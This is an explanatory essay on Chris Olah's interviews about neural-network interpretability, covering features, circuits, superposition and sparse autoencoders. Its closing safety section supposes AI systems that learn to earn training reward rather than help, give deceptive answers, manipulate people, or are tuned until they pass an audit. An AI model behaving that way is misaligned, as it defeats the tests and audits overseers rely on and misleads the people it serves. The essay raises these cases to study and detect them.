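# Chris Olah's long interviews on neural network interpretability, 2021 to 2024

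## The three interviews and the idea of reading algorithms from a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained neural network runs, starting from the numbers inside it. Chris Olah helped found the field. He worked on it first at Google Brain, then as head of the interpretability team at OpenAI, and since 2021 at Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded. He publishes most of his work in long, illustrated technical articles, but he also explains it in plain language in three podcast interviews.

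Rob Wiblin hosted the first two interviews in August 2021, when Anthropic was a few months old. 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, released on 4 August, covers the technical work. Wiblin introduced it as Olah's first podcast and first long interview. *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), released on 11 August, covers his career. The third interview is part of an episode that Lex Fridman released on 11 November 2024. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* covers more than five hours of conversation. Olah speaks in roughly the last hour, after Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who works on the character of its Claude models. The transcripts contain some errors. Fridman's has "superstition" for superposition and "shortcuts" for circuits, and Wiblin's has "weight tie-in"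 for weight tying.

Much of the first interview restates two articles. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed the vocabulary of features and circuits. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined a newer image model, CLIP. The articles are more cautious than the interview in several places.

### A program that nobody wrote

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a single number called its activation. In the image models Olah studied, a neuron with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … outputs max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where b is a constant. A neuron therefore excites the next one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training sets the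 weights by gradient descent. A computer works out how the network's error would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Olah corrected Wiblin on one detail, explaining that training usually changes the strengths of the connections but not which neurons are connected.

No programmer can write down rules that sort photographs by their content, yet people can train a network that does it. Olah wants to know how the network does it. He told Wiblin that if an alien organism with such abilities landed on Earth, biologists would fight for the right to study it, and that if somebody had found a program with them on the internet in 2012, everybody would have rushed to take it apart. He put the same question to Fridman three years later in nearly the same words, and added that he was often surprised how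 few people were asking it.

Olah takes the comparison with a found program quite literally. In 2021 he likened neurons to the variables of a computer program and weights to its instructions. In 2024 he made an equivalent comparison, likening the weights to a compiled binary and the activations to the memory it works on. Companies ship software as long strings of machine instructions without names or comments, so an engineer has to work backwards to find out what the program does. An instruction to add register 3 to register 5 means little until the engineer learns that one register holds a price and the other a tax. Similarly, a weight of 0.8 between two neurons means little until we know what the neurons respond to. If the earlier neuron responds to wheels and the later one to cars, the weight is part of a rule for recognising cars.

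In the 2024 interview, Olah adds a comparison from biology. People design a network's architecture, which he compares to a scaffold, and its training objective, which he compares to a light, and the circuits grow on the scaffold towards the light. This does not quite fit the comparison to a compiled program. An engineer studying a binary knows there is something legible to recover because a person wrote its source code, but a network never had source code. It is an open factual question whether a network's weights break down into steps that a person can follow, and Olah's case rests on examples in which they do. The comparison to growth does, however, explain a rule he gave Fridman, "gradient descent is smarter than you". Researchers should catalogue what they find in a network rather than decide beforehand what it must contain and then search for it.

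### Features and circuits

Most of the examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons that was state of the art in 2015. Olah spent about five years studying it, alongside other work.

A feature is a network's counterpart of a variable. Olah told Wiblin that a feature is usually a single neuron, such as one that responds to a curve or to a change of colour. Olah and colleagues had already defined a feature more exactly as a direction, meaning a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. A single neuron is the special case in which all the other neurons have weight zero. By 2024 Olah no longer treated single neurons as the usual case. He told Fridman that features are idealised neurons, the things researchers would have liked the neurons to be, since many real neurons respond to several unrelated things at once. A circuit is a set of features, together with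 the weights that connect them, that computes later features from earlier ones.

To understand a weight, one has to know what both of the things it connects represent. Olah told Wiblin that researchers often inspect the weights of a network's first layer, whose inputs are the red, green and blue values of the picture, but almost never those of any other layer, where the inputs are neurons of unknown meaning. One remedy, borrowed from neuroscience, is to run many photographs through the network and collect those that activate a given neuron most. But photographs mix things together, so if the photographs that activate a neuron most all show dogs on lawns, it may be responding to the dogs or to the grass.

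Feature visualization avoids this problem. It uses the same calculus as training, but changes the picture instead of the weights. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how the neuron's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Whatever appears in the final picture is there because it made the neuron fire, so the method separates cause from correlation. Olah says the pictures have lurid colours because the procedure creates an extreme stimulus, and many detectors of lines and curves respond more strongly when the two sides differ in colour, whatever the colours are. His team also used the pictures as names, because a diagram that shows a car is easier to follow than one labelled "mixed4c:447".

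Olah told Fridman that the car neuron has strong connections to neurons for windows, wheels and car bodies in the previous layer. The connection between two neurons in this kind of network is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image, so the weights also encode position. The weights from the window neuron are positive in the upper part of the grid, and those from the wheel neuron are positive in the lower part. The circuit therefore detects a car by checking for windows at the top, bodywork in the middle and wheels at the bottom. Olah rightly calls this crude, but it is interesting because he read it off the weights.

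The dog-head circuit is more elaborate. InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the network has many neurons for parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced two mirrored pathways across several layers, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. At each step a pathway builds a better detector for its own direction and inhibits the other pathway, which is consistent with the fact that a head cannot face both ways. Later neurons take input from both pathways and respond to a dog's head facing either way. Other details also fit this reading, such as units for a head with a neck that respond to the head only on the correct side of the neck. The network could have got by with responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and the researchers were somewhat surprised that gradient descent had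 found the tidier solution. They also noted that some connections bypass the two pathways, and in 2020 they had not yet tested their account by editing the weights.

For Olah, such a test separates understanding from a plausible story. In the strongest version he described to Wiblin, you take a network with every weight set to zero, write in by hand the weights that your theory of the circuit calls for, and see whether the result does the same job. You can also splice it into the original network in place of the part you claim to understand. His team had written the weights by hand for curve detectors, which come in families that cover every orientation. They found that a full curve detector gets positive input from simpler curve detectors at each point along its curve and negative input from those with the opposite orientation, and they rebuilt the circuit from that description. *Zoom In*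 describes the outcome more modestly than the interview does. The handmade weights "significantly mimic" the original neurons, and the trained circuit also contains many small weights whose role the researchers did not know. Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood by August 2021 had 50,000 parameters. The largest language models then had hundreds of billions.

### Do all networks learn the same things?

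This work would be much less useful if every network were different inside. Olah compares it to anatomy: if early anatomists had found that no two species shared even an organ like the heart, few would have kept dissecting new animals. Universality is the hypothesis that the same features and circuits form in different models trained on similar tasks. Olah and colleagues thought the study of circuits could continue without it. If it holds in a strong form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features, but if it is mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and start again whenever those models changed.

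The best evidence comes from early vision. The researchers found both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, four image models with different designs. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine, sharp texture on one side of a patch and smooth or blurred texture on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. Olah told Wiblin he had never heard of anyone predicting these detectors, so their repeated appearance is stronger evidence than that of curve detectors, which are an obvious thing to look for.

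Even so, *Zoom In* calls its evidence anecdotal. The evidence covers a couple of low-level features, and *Zoom In* says a proper demonstration would need to find several well-characterised features across many models, with the same weight structure between them in each. Seventeen months later, Olah told Wiblin that networks are "literally learning the same weights", and that he found the recurrence of whole circuits the most remarkable part. The 2020 article does not support a claim that strong about circuits.

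Wiblin objected that researchers train these models on similar photographs, full of cats, dogs and grass, so the shared features might reflect the pictures and reveal nothing deep about vision. Olah answered that models trained on Places, a dataset of buildings and scenes without the cats and dogs, form many of the same early features. In later layers, the Places models have neurons for the angle from which one sees a building, while the ImageNet models have neurons for dog parts. Curve detectors evidently do not depend on pictures of dogs, but the shared features could still depend on what photographs have in common. People take them with cameras that blur the background, and any large set will contain lines, curves and changes of focus. Wiblin then asked whether a network trained by aliens would have the same features, and Olah said that the idea was tempting but "purely supposition".

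Animal brains offer a more independent comparison, because they were not trained on ImageNet. Neuroscientists already knew of Gabor filters, simple detectors of oriented stripes that also form in the first layers of vision models, and of curve detectors in monkeys. These matches are suggestive, but researchers who know what brains contain may be quick to see the same features in a network. In 2020 Olah and colleagues therefore proposed a harder test. They said it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if biologists found a feature that was first discovered in artificial networks, and some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors were a candidate. In 2024 Olah told Fridman that follow-up work had since found these detectors in "rats or mice". This result, with the discovery in networks coming first as the test required, is the biggest change in the case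 for universality between the two technical interviews. But it is a single feature from early vision, and Olah himself spoke of only a few data points. He described as wild speculation his view that many systems, natural and artificial, converge on the same way of dividing up the world. He reasoned that some concepts make the world simpler to describe, as the idea of a line does when describing a room.

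The question extends to more abstract features in CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Near the end of its image-processing side, the researchers found neurons that respond to a subject in almost any visual form. One fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". A neuron for yellow also fires for the written words "banana" and "lemon". In 2005 the neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues had reported cells in the human brain that respond in this way to the actress Halle Berry, in pictures and in writing, and Olah presents the resemblance as further evidence of universality. Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from the layer in question and judged 76 per cent interpretable, with a margin of 12 points either way. A further 18 per cent had several unrelated but readable meanings. Olah told Wiblin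 that about 5 per cent of the layer concerned geography, which he would never have guessed. The article's own estimate is around 4 per cent, or up to 8 on a looser definition.

CLIP, though, is weaker evidence that different networks learn the same concepts than it sounds in the interviews. Olah told Fridman that every network his team looked at had a neuron for Donald Trump. The article makes this claim about the CLIP models, which are closely related. It links the neuron to the date of the training data, which was collected in 2019, and suggests that data from 2016 might also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron. Wiblin's objection that similar data produces similar features applies here too. Other neurons varied even among these models. Every model had one for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom and apparently represented it as part of Europe. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*,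 a summary of the research, adds that CLIP can often recognise a photograph of San Francisco although the team never found a San Francisco neuron, so the information must be in some combination of neurons. Comparing models neuron by neuron may therefore miss features they share, and it cannot settle whether different networks learn the same concepts at this level of abstraction.

Later work extended the finding to language models. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports neurons that respond to the content of images inside a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that was originally trained only on text. Changing these neurons' activations can remove a concept from the caption the system writes, so they have a causal effect on the output. Olah described a more direct test of universality to Fridman. His team at Anthropic trained a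 small language model twice, extracted features from each copy by a method that looks at combinations of neurons, and found analogous features in both. This shows that the features are not an accident of one training run, but both models had only one layer and were trained in the same way, so the experiment did not test whether the features would also appear with a different architecture or different text.

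### What counts as understanding

These disputes over evidence stem from a disagreement about what it means to understand a network. Olah told Wiblin that a colleague he respected had, years earlier, dismissed all interpretability research as "bullshit". Olah thinks the field is "pre-paradigmatic", a diagnosis he credits to Tom McGrath of DeepMind. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In his account, researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, which means they agree on which questions matter and what would count as an answer. Researchers in a young field have no such agreement, so rival schools talk past each other and borrow standards from neighbouring fields. Interpretability researchers with a background in machine learning want a benchmark that scores how interpretable a method makes a model. Those from human-computer interaction want user studies that test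 whether an explanation helped people predict what the model would do.

Olah accepts both standards as legitimate but proposes a third, that of natural science: a statement about a network should be true and falsifiable. "This neuron detects curves because of these weights" qualifies, since it implies what will happen to the neuron if someone alters the weights. He contrasts this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to a classifier's answer. He told Wiblin that "mattered" is hard even to define rigorously in a network so far from linear, and that a user study may be the more sensible way to judge such a map. He told Fridman that even a principled saliency map would show only where the evidence for "dog" lay, not the algorithm that used it. He and his colleagues began to say "mechanistic" interpretability partly to mark this difference.

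CLIP provides an example of the standard. If its neurons respond to a written word much as they do to the thing it names, writing on an object should change how the model classifies it. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed the experiment once the team knew that the model could read. When they laid the word "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, the model classified the picture as an iPod with 95.5 per cent confidence. Olah thought people made too much of this as a security problem. He valued it because a claim about the inside of a network had led to a prediction about its behaviour that anyone could check.

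This rigour limits scope. A claim about a dozen neurons can be nearly as secure as a piece of arithmetic, but it reveals little about what the whole model will do. In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped that with enough effort researchers could break statements about behaviour down into statements about circuits, much as mathematicians can trace theorems back to axioms. This was still a hope in 2024, when Olah described to Fridman a ladder that the field had yet to climb. His use of Kuhn had changed in the meantime. In the first interview he described a field without a paradigm. By 2024 he was defending the practice of pushing one hypothesis about features as far as it would go, which he called the heart of Kuhn's "normal science", the work people do once they have a paradigm. His own school had perhaps settled on one, though he also told Fridman that "mechanistic interpretability" had become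 an umbrella term for quite varied work.

Wiblin also asked why a handful of people should do better with artificial networks than neuroscience has done with the brain, which it has not explained despite decades of work and a far larger workforce. Olah called the worry real but listed several practical advantages. A neuroscientist can record from a few neurons at a time, for a limited number of stimuli, whereas he can read every neuron on any input. Neuroscientists want a connectome, the full wiring diagram of a brain, and he already has the equivalent for his networks, along with the exact strength of each connection. Vision models apply the same detector at every position in an image, which by his estimate leaves perhaps 10,000 times fewer distinct neurons to study than a comparable biological network would have. Researchers can also all study the same models, and OpenAI's Microscope website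 let them look up any neuron in a set of standard ones. He added to Fridman that the neurons do not change while one studies them, and that one can delete a neuron or edit a connection, watch what happens and then undo it.

These advantages of access answer only part of the objection. They make it easy to test an idea about a neuron, but researchers still have to come up with the idea, and the neuron may not be the right unit to study. Olah was more open about this in 2024 than in 2021. He told Fridman that the work is really hard even when everything in the network is visible, and that after his years of studying InceptionV1, lots of its neurons still had no obvious meaning.

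## Superposition: why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers call the mixing of unrelated meanings in one neuron polysemanticity. Late in the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked Olah which doubts about his research troubled him, and polysemanticity was one. Wiblin's example was a neuron that detects both cars and the Queen of England. Olah mentioned a theory that networks lack the space to give every concept its own neuron, but said researchers did not know the cause. He also could not say whether the problem would fade in larger networks, because they have more neurons but can also represent more things worth representing.

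He also raised the worse possibility that a network might spread something so thinly over many neurons that it accounts for very little of what any one of them does. A researcher who inspected the neurons one at a time would miss it, because it would be "hiding between the neurons". Olah wondered whether one could unfold a network into a larger one whose neurons each had a single meaning. By his 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he had a hypothesis called superposition that explained the mixed neurons, and a method that does something close to the unfolding.

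### From word arithmetic to shared space

Olah's argument to Fridman starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that features are directions and that more activation along a direction means more of that feature. Without this property, a neuron's activation might mean one thing between 1 and 2 and something quite different between 3 and 4. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that, because a neuron works from a weighted sum of its inputs, a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature is a direction, but not if it has a more complicated code.

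Olah's evidence comes from word embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Similarly, "sushi" minus "Japan" plus "Italy" gives "pizza". This works because gender and country are directions that one can change without changing the rest of the meaning, such as royalty or food.

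A word embedding may have only 500 or 1,000 dimensions. In 500 dimensions, at most 500 directions can all be at right angles to each other, so if every concept needed its own direction at right angles to the rest, the embedding could hold only 500 concepts. Basic distinctions such as singular versus plural and noun versus verb would come first, and Olah doubted that Italy would be included. If embeddings still have directions for Italy, Japan and many other countries, some of the directions must overlap.

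Overlap would normally ruin the information, but most concepts are sparse, meaning they are absent most of the time. Few sentences mention Japan, and fewer mention both Japan and Italy. Olah cites compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics. If you squeeze a long list of numbers into a shorter one, you generally cannot get the long list back, but if you know it was mostly zeros, you often can. According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks rely on this to represent more features than they have dimensions.

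The strongest version of the hypothesis covers computation as well as storage. Olah imagines an "upstairs model", a much larger network in which every neuron has one meaning and few neurons connect to each other. The network we observe would be a compressed version of it, small enough to run well on ordinary hardware. He thinks this might explain why attempts to design sparse networks have mostly disappointed. Gradient descent may already be searching through sparse networks more efficiently than the designers could.

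### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows the benefit and the drawback of sharing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes three features in a plane, represented by arrows of length 1 set 120° apart. Suppose each feature is either absent (0) or present (1). The network adds up the arrows of the features that are present. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's own arrow. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1 and with each of the others −0.5, so each feature that is present lowers the other two readings by 0.5. The network then replaces negative readings with zero. If each feature is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the results are as follows.

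| Features present | Readings | After the cut-off | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 85.7% |
| One | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 13.5% |
| Two | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.7% |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.01% |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it exactly. With two, it identifies both but at half strength, and with all three, the arrows cancel and the result is the same as if none were present. These errors are rare, so the average squared error is about 0.004 per input, compared with 0.05 for a network that gives two features a dimension each and ignores the third. But if every feature were present half the time, sharing dimensions would do worse than ignoring one feature, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.50.

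This shows that the arrangement is possible, but training might not find it. Elhage and colleagues tested whether it would, using networks small enough to inspect completely. In their artificial data, each of n features was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the features x into m dimensions and reconstruct them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where each column of W is the direction of one feature and ReLU is the same cut-off at zero. The loss was the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

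Without the ReLU, the network kept only the most important features, one for each dimension it had. With the ReLU it did the same on dense data, but it began to overlap features as the data became sparser. This happened both with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 in 20. With five features in two dimensions, the network kept only two when the data was dense. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The ReLU removes negative interference, so this interference adds no error as long as only one feature is present.

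So training can produce superposition, at least when researchers supply sparse features and train the network to reconstruct them all. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and suspected that the neat shapes were partly an artifact of the set-up. Theorists are still working out how this small model behaves. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes full representation, in which the network keeps every feature, from a partial phase. In the partial phase, features already overlap but the network still drops some of them, even though all are equally important.

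### How much fits

Fridman asked how many concepts a network could hold. Olah answered that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so space for directions is probably not the limit. A standard argument with random directions shows why. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions has at most a 2·exp(−dε²/2) chance of exceeding ε in absolute value. N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so if N is below exp(dε²/4), the expected number of pairs that exceed ε is less than one, and some set of N directions must have no such pair. If we accept cosines up to 0.3, this guarantees about 77,000 directions in 500 dimensions and about 6 billion in 1,000.

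However, small overlaps add up. If five features are present and each has a cosine of 0.3 with a sixth that is absent, the readout for the sixth is 1.5, which is more than a present feature would give on its own. The number of features present at once therefore matters most. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that works for every combination of k present features needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs only about k dimensions, apart from a logarithmic factor, but it requires much more computation than one layer of a network can do.

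Computing with features is more demanding than storing them. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit on fixed-depth networks that compute certain families of yes-or-no features. A layer of width m can store exponentially many such features, but under the proof's assumptions the network can compute only on the order of m²/log m. This fits Olah's remark to Fridman that the number of parameters sets an upper bound, because the features still need weights to connect them. So the upstairs model could be far larger than the network we observe, but probably not exponentially larger.

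### Mixed neurons are not proof

Olah told Fridman that researchers observe polysemanticity, while superposition is a hypothesis that would explain it. There are other possible explanations. For example, if two features at right angles, each lined up with its own neuron, are both rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, even though the features do not overlap and rotating back separates them perfectly. Shi and colleagues also describe work in which several features ended up on the same neuron because of the random starting weights, even though the networks had room for all of them.

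*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives a different reason, based on how language models learn. Suppose four contexts never occur together, each is followed by its own next word, and the model has a single neuron that can only be on or off. If the neuron fires for one context, the model predicts that context's next word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires for two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though the contexts never occur together. Bricken and colleagues built networks without superposition by forcing very few neurons to fire at a time, but the neurons still had mixed meanings.

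Polysemanticity is a problem whatever its cause. If two connected neurons each respond to three things, the weight between them could stand for any of nine interactions. In 2021 Olah hoped that features would become crisper as models improved, but a year later *Toy Models*, which he co-wrote, said that clean neurons seemed rare in large language models.

### Unfolding a network

If superposition is the cause, there is an established remedy called dictionary learning. You look for a long list of directions, the dictionary, such that you can write each set of activations as a sum of just a few of them. Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns such a list. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe, it takes the activations x of the model under study and computes

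fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is, eᵢ holds the weights that detect it, dᵢ is its direction, cᵢ and b are constants, and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make the average of this loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The autoencoder learns its features without labels, by minimising a loss with two terms. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to use few at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two. The second term includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by making fᵢ small and dᵢ long.

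Bricken and colleagues worried that dictionary learning methods more powerful than sparse autoencoders might recover features that the model itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder is built much like a layer of a language model, so it should be about as good as that layer at recovering features.

The researchers tried the method on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 most closely. One of its features responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which the feature was active, and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. When the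 researchers switched the feature off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic. No single neuron matched the feature well, and the closest match responded to a mixture of foreign languages. The second copy of the model had a similar feature, and the activity of the two features had a correlation of 0.91. Olah later cited this second copy to Fridman as evidence for universality. The researchers admit that they picked such features because they were easy to test.

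*Toy Models* had shown that superposition is possible. The Arabic feature is practically invisible to anyone who studies neurons one by one, and Olah had feared this kind of content in 2021. He told Fridman he had half expected the project to end with an explanation of why superposition made networks intractable. Instead, he said, "a very natural simple technique just works". He credited Cunningham and colleagues with very similar results at about the same time, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Those results came from models with more layers, which made it less likely that the method worked only because Anthropic's model was so simple.

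Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three autoencoders on activations from its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Many features respond to the same concept in different languages, and some also respond to pictures, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. But some features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Their share rose from 2 per cent in the smallest autoencoder to 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features.

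The best-known feature from this work responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all about the bridge, and weaker ones include other bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the time this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The Arabic feature has a milder form of this weakness, since only a quarter of the tokens that barely activate it are Arabic. Olah had described the same pattern in neurons, and cited the weak activations of clean neurons as one hint that they also represented something else. Features are much cleaner than neurons, but their weak activations suggest the same thing.

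### Could the hypothesis be wrong?

Fridman asked whether linear representations would hold up in larger models. Olah said that everything he had seen so far was consistent with them. He mentioned work on multidimensional features, in which a concept occupies a curved set of directions, but said this still seemed linear to him. He thought it was not yet clear what to make of reports of non-linear representations in very small models.

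That answer makes the hypothesis rather hard to refute. A model that stores the days of the week in a circle needs two dimensions to do so, so it does not have one direction for each day in the simple sense of the king and queen example. If curves count as linear, the claim is weaker. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what you take the features to be. Bricken and colleagues mention an apparent counterexample that disappeared once another researcher chose different features. The new features may well have been the right description, but critics need to know in advance which result would count against the hypothesis. Shi and colleagues report that researchers have since found both curved and multidimensional representations in trained language models, though nobody knows how common they are.

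Olah argues for pursuing the hypothesis anyway, borrowing his colleague Tom Henighan's comparison to the theory of caloric, a fluid that supposedly flowed from hot objects to cold ones. The theory was false but hard to disprove, and Olah says the people who developed the original combustion engines believed in it. He also thinks society benefits from having people who are almost irrationally committed to particular hypotheses, because they either get somewhere or show that a serious attempt has failed. This is a fair defence of the research, but it isn't evidence for the hypothesis. The comparison also suggests testing whether the methods built on the hypothesis work, since an engine can run even if its builder is wrong about heat.

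### What the tools miss

Olah told Fridman that he ultimately wanted to understand a model's computation, not only its features. One obstacle is what he calls interference weights. Suppose a neuron in the next layer is meant to respond only to the first of the three features at 120°, so its weights point along the first arrow. Because the arrows are not at right angles, the neuron also has a weight of −0.5 from each of the other two features. These connections do not exist in the upstairs model, but a researcher who lists the weights between features will find them. Bricken and colleagues probably saw this effect in their two copies of the Arabic feature. Both copies made Arabic tokens more likely, but their small effects on other tokens hardly matched, as one would expect if those effects came from how each model happened to pack its features together.

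The other obstacle is what Olah calls dark matter. He compares sparse autoencoders to telescopes: better ones reveal more and smaller stars, but there is a lot of evidence that researchers still see only a very small fraction of them. Some of the rest may be impossible to find with any realistic amount of computation. In Claude 3 Sonnet, sparse autoencoders left up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained. This remainder may come from rare features that a larger dictionary would find, or from structure that is not a sum of sparse directions. In the second case, better autoencoders would not help, and the remainder would be evidence against the hypothesis.

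In March 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs, which try to show how a model's features interact to produce its answers. The researchers replaced parts of a model with a substitute built from sparse features, then traced which features contributed to which others and to the answer, one prompt at a time. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. This is real progress on the goal Olah described to Fridman, but the graphs describe the substitute, which can give the same answers as the original model while working differently.

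Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried the practical test in the same month, comparing ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, which is a single direction in activation space fitted to labelled examples, did better than detectors built from the features of sparse autoencoders, especially on kinds of request missing from the training data. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Since a probe is itself a direction, its success fits the linear representation hypothesis well, but the learned dictionary did badly. However, researchers can only train a probe for something they already know to look for, whereas Olah values dictionaries because they can turn up things nobody thought of.

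A result from 2026 raises doubts about how researchers judge a dictionary. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, even though their directions could barely move from their random starting positions. Olah had told Fridman that the interpretable features which "just start to fall out" of an autoencoder were a non-trivial validation of superposition. If nearly random directions can do almost as well, good scores on those tests are much weaker evidence than he suggested. The case for the Arabic feature is stronger, because Bricken and colleagues also switched it off, compared it with every neuron and found it again in a second model. However, they studied only a few hand-picked features in such detail.

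## What interpretability could do for safety

Wiblin opened the technical interview for 80,000 Hours by asking Olah how he saw the problem of making AI safe. Olah said he had no very confident view. He had often been wrong about machine learning, and he thought theorising about the dangers in advance could easily mislead people. He preferred to find out how real systems work and how they might fail, so his case for interpretability does not depend on one particular account of how AI goes wrong.

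### Problems nobody thought to test for

Developers test a model on the datasets they have and in the situations that worry them, but Olah objects that this covers only the cases somebody thought of. A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Suppose one model has learned to help its users and another has learned only to earn its training reward. As long as helpful answers earn the reward, both models give the same answers, so testing those answers cannot distinguish them. The difference appears later, when helpful answers no longer earn the reward. Finding it earlier requires examining the algorithm that produces the answers.

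Olah saw a small version of this in the large language models of 2021, which answered a question correctly when it was phrased one way and wrongly when it was phrased another, although they evidently had the knowledge. He called this lying "in some sense", and later in the interview decided that "bullshit" was perhaps more accurate. He also pointed out that average error falls smoothly as models grow, while particular skills, such as some kinds of arithmetic, appear abruptly. A good test result for one model may therefore be a poor guide to how the next will behave.

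His best example of an unexpected finding comes from CLIP, the image model with the Spider-Man neuron. It has neurons for almost every trait protected by American anti-discrimination law, including age, religion, pregnancy, parenthood, mental health and physical disability. Researchers were already watching for racial and gender bias, but Olah doubted that they had considered whether an image model might discriminate against parents.

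CLIP's parenthood neuron shows that the model can pick out signs of parenthood, but not that any system built on it treats parents worse. Finding that out would require a test, which nobody would have thought to run without the neuron. Olah did not want to delete such neurons, because one that responds to offensive material might help the model match an offensive picture with a caption that rebuts it. He also conceded that he knew of no compelling case where such a discovery had led to a better system.

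### Four degrees of success

Wiblin asked how interpretability might prevent a disaster, and Olah described several scenarios, from best to worst. In the best, researchers understand everything inside a transformative AI system, one powerful enough to remake society, and can be confident that it is not lying to anyone. If they can't understand everything, they might understand one part, such as its social reasoning, well enough to tell whether it is being manipulative. Failing that, they might have some chance of catching some problems and trying again. Finally, even if they could not vouch for the most powerful system, the problems they caught in weaker ones would help society learn how common such problems are.

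If half of all training runs produced a dangerous system, and an audit caught 80 per cent of those with no false alarms, restarting training whenever the audit found something would reduce the share of released systems that are dangerous from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. This assumes that each attempt is independent. Developers who keep adjusting the same system until the audit finds nothing may only be training it to pass the audit.

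Wiblin accepted that finding 80 per cent of the problems would be worthwhile for cars or new drugs. But he said it would not reassure people who expect AI to reach superintelligence very quickly, because they think any error that was missed could be a catastrophe. Olah replied that he still hoped to catch every problem, and had been describing what his work would contribute in progressively worse scenarios. He added that even people who expect fast, but not extremely fast, progress should want the evidence. Companies and governments would have to coordinate over a dangerous system, and that is much easier once somebody has caught a weaker system manipulating people than while the problem is still abstract.

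In this reply, partial detection helps by persuading people to act, rather than by protecting them directly. People would need enough time to act between the first clear warning and the arrival of the dangerous system, and Wiblin's pessimists doubt people will have it.

### From 50,000 parameters to 175 billion

Olah told Wiblin that scale scared him more than any other doubt about his research. He called himself relatively optimistic, by which he meant above 50 per cent, and added that the person leading the work was probably "slightly delusionally optimistic" about it.

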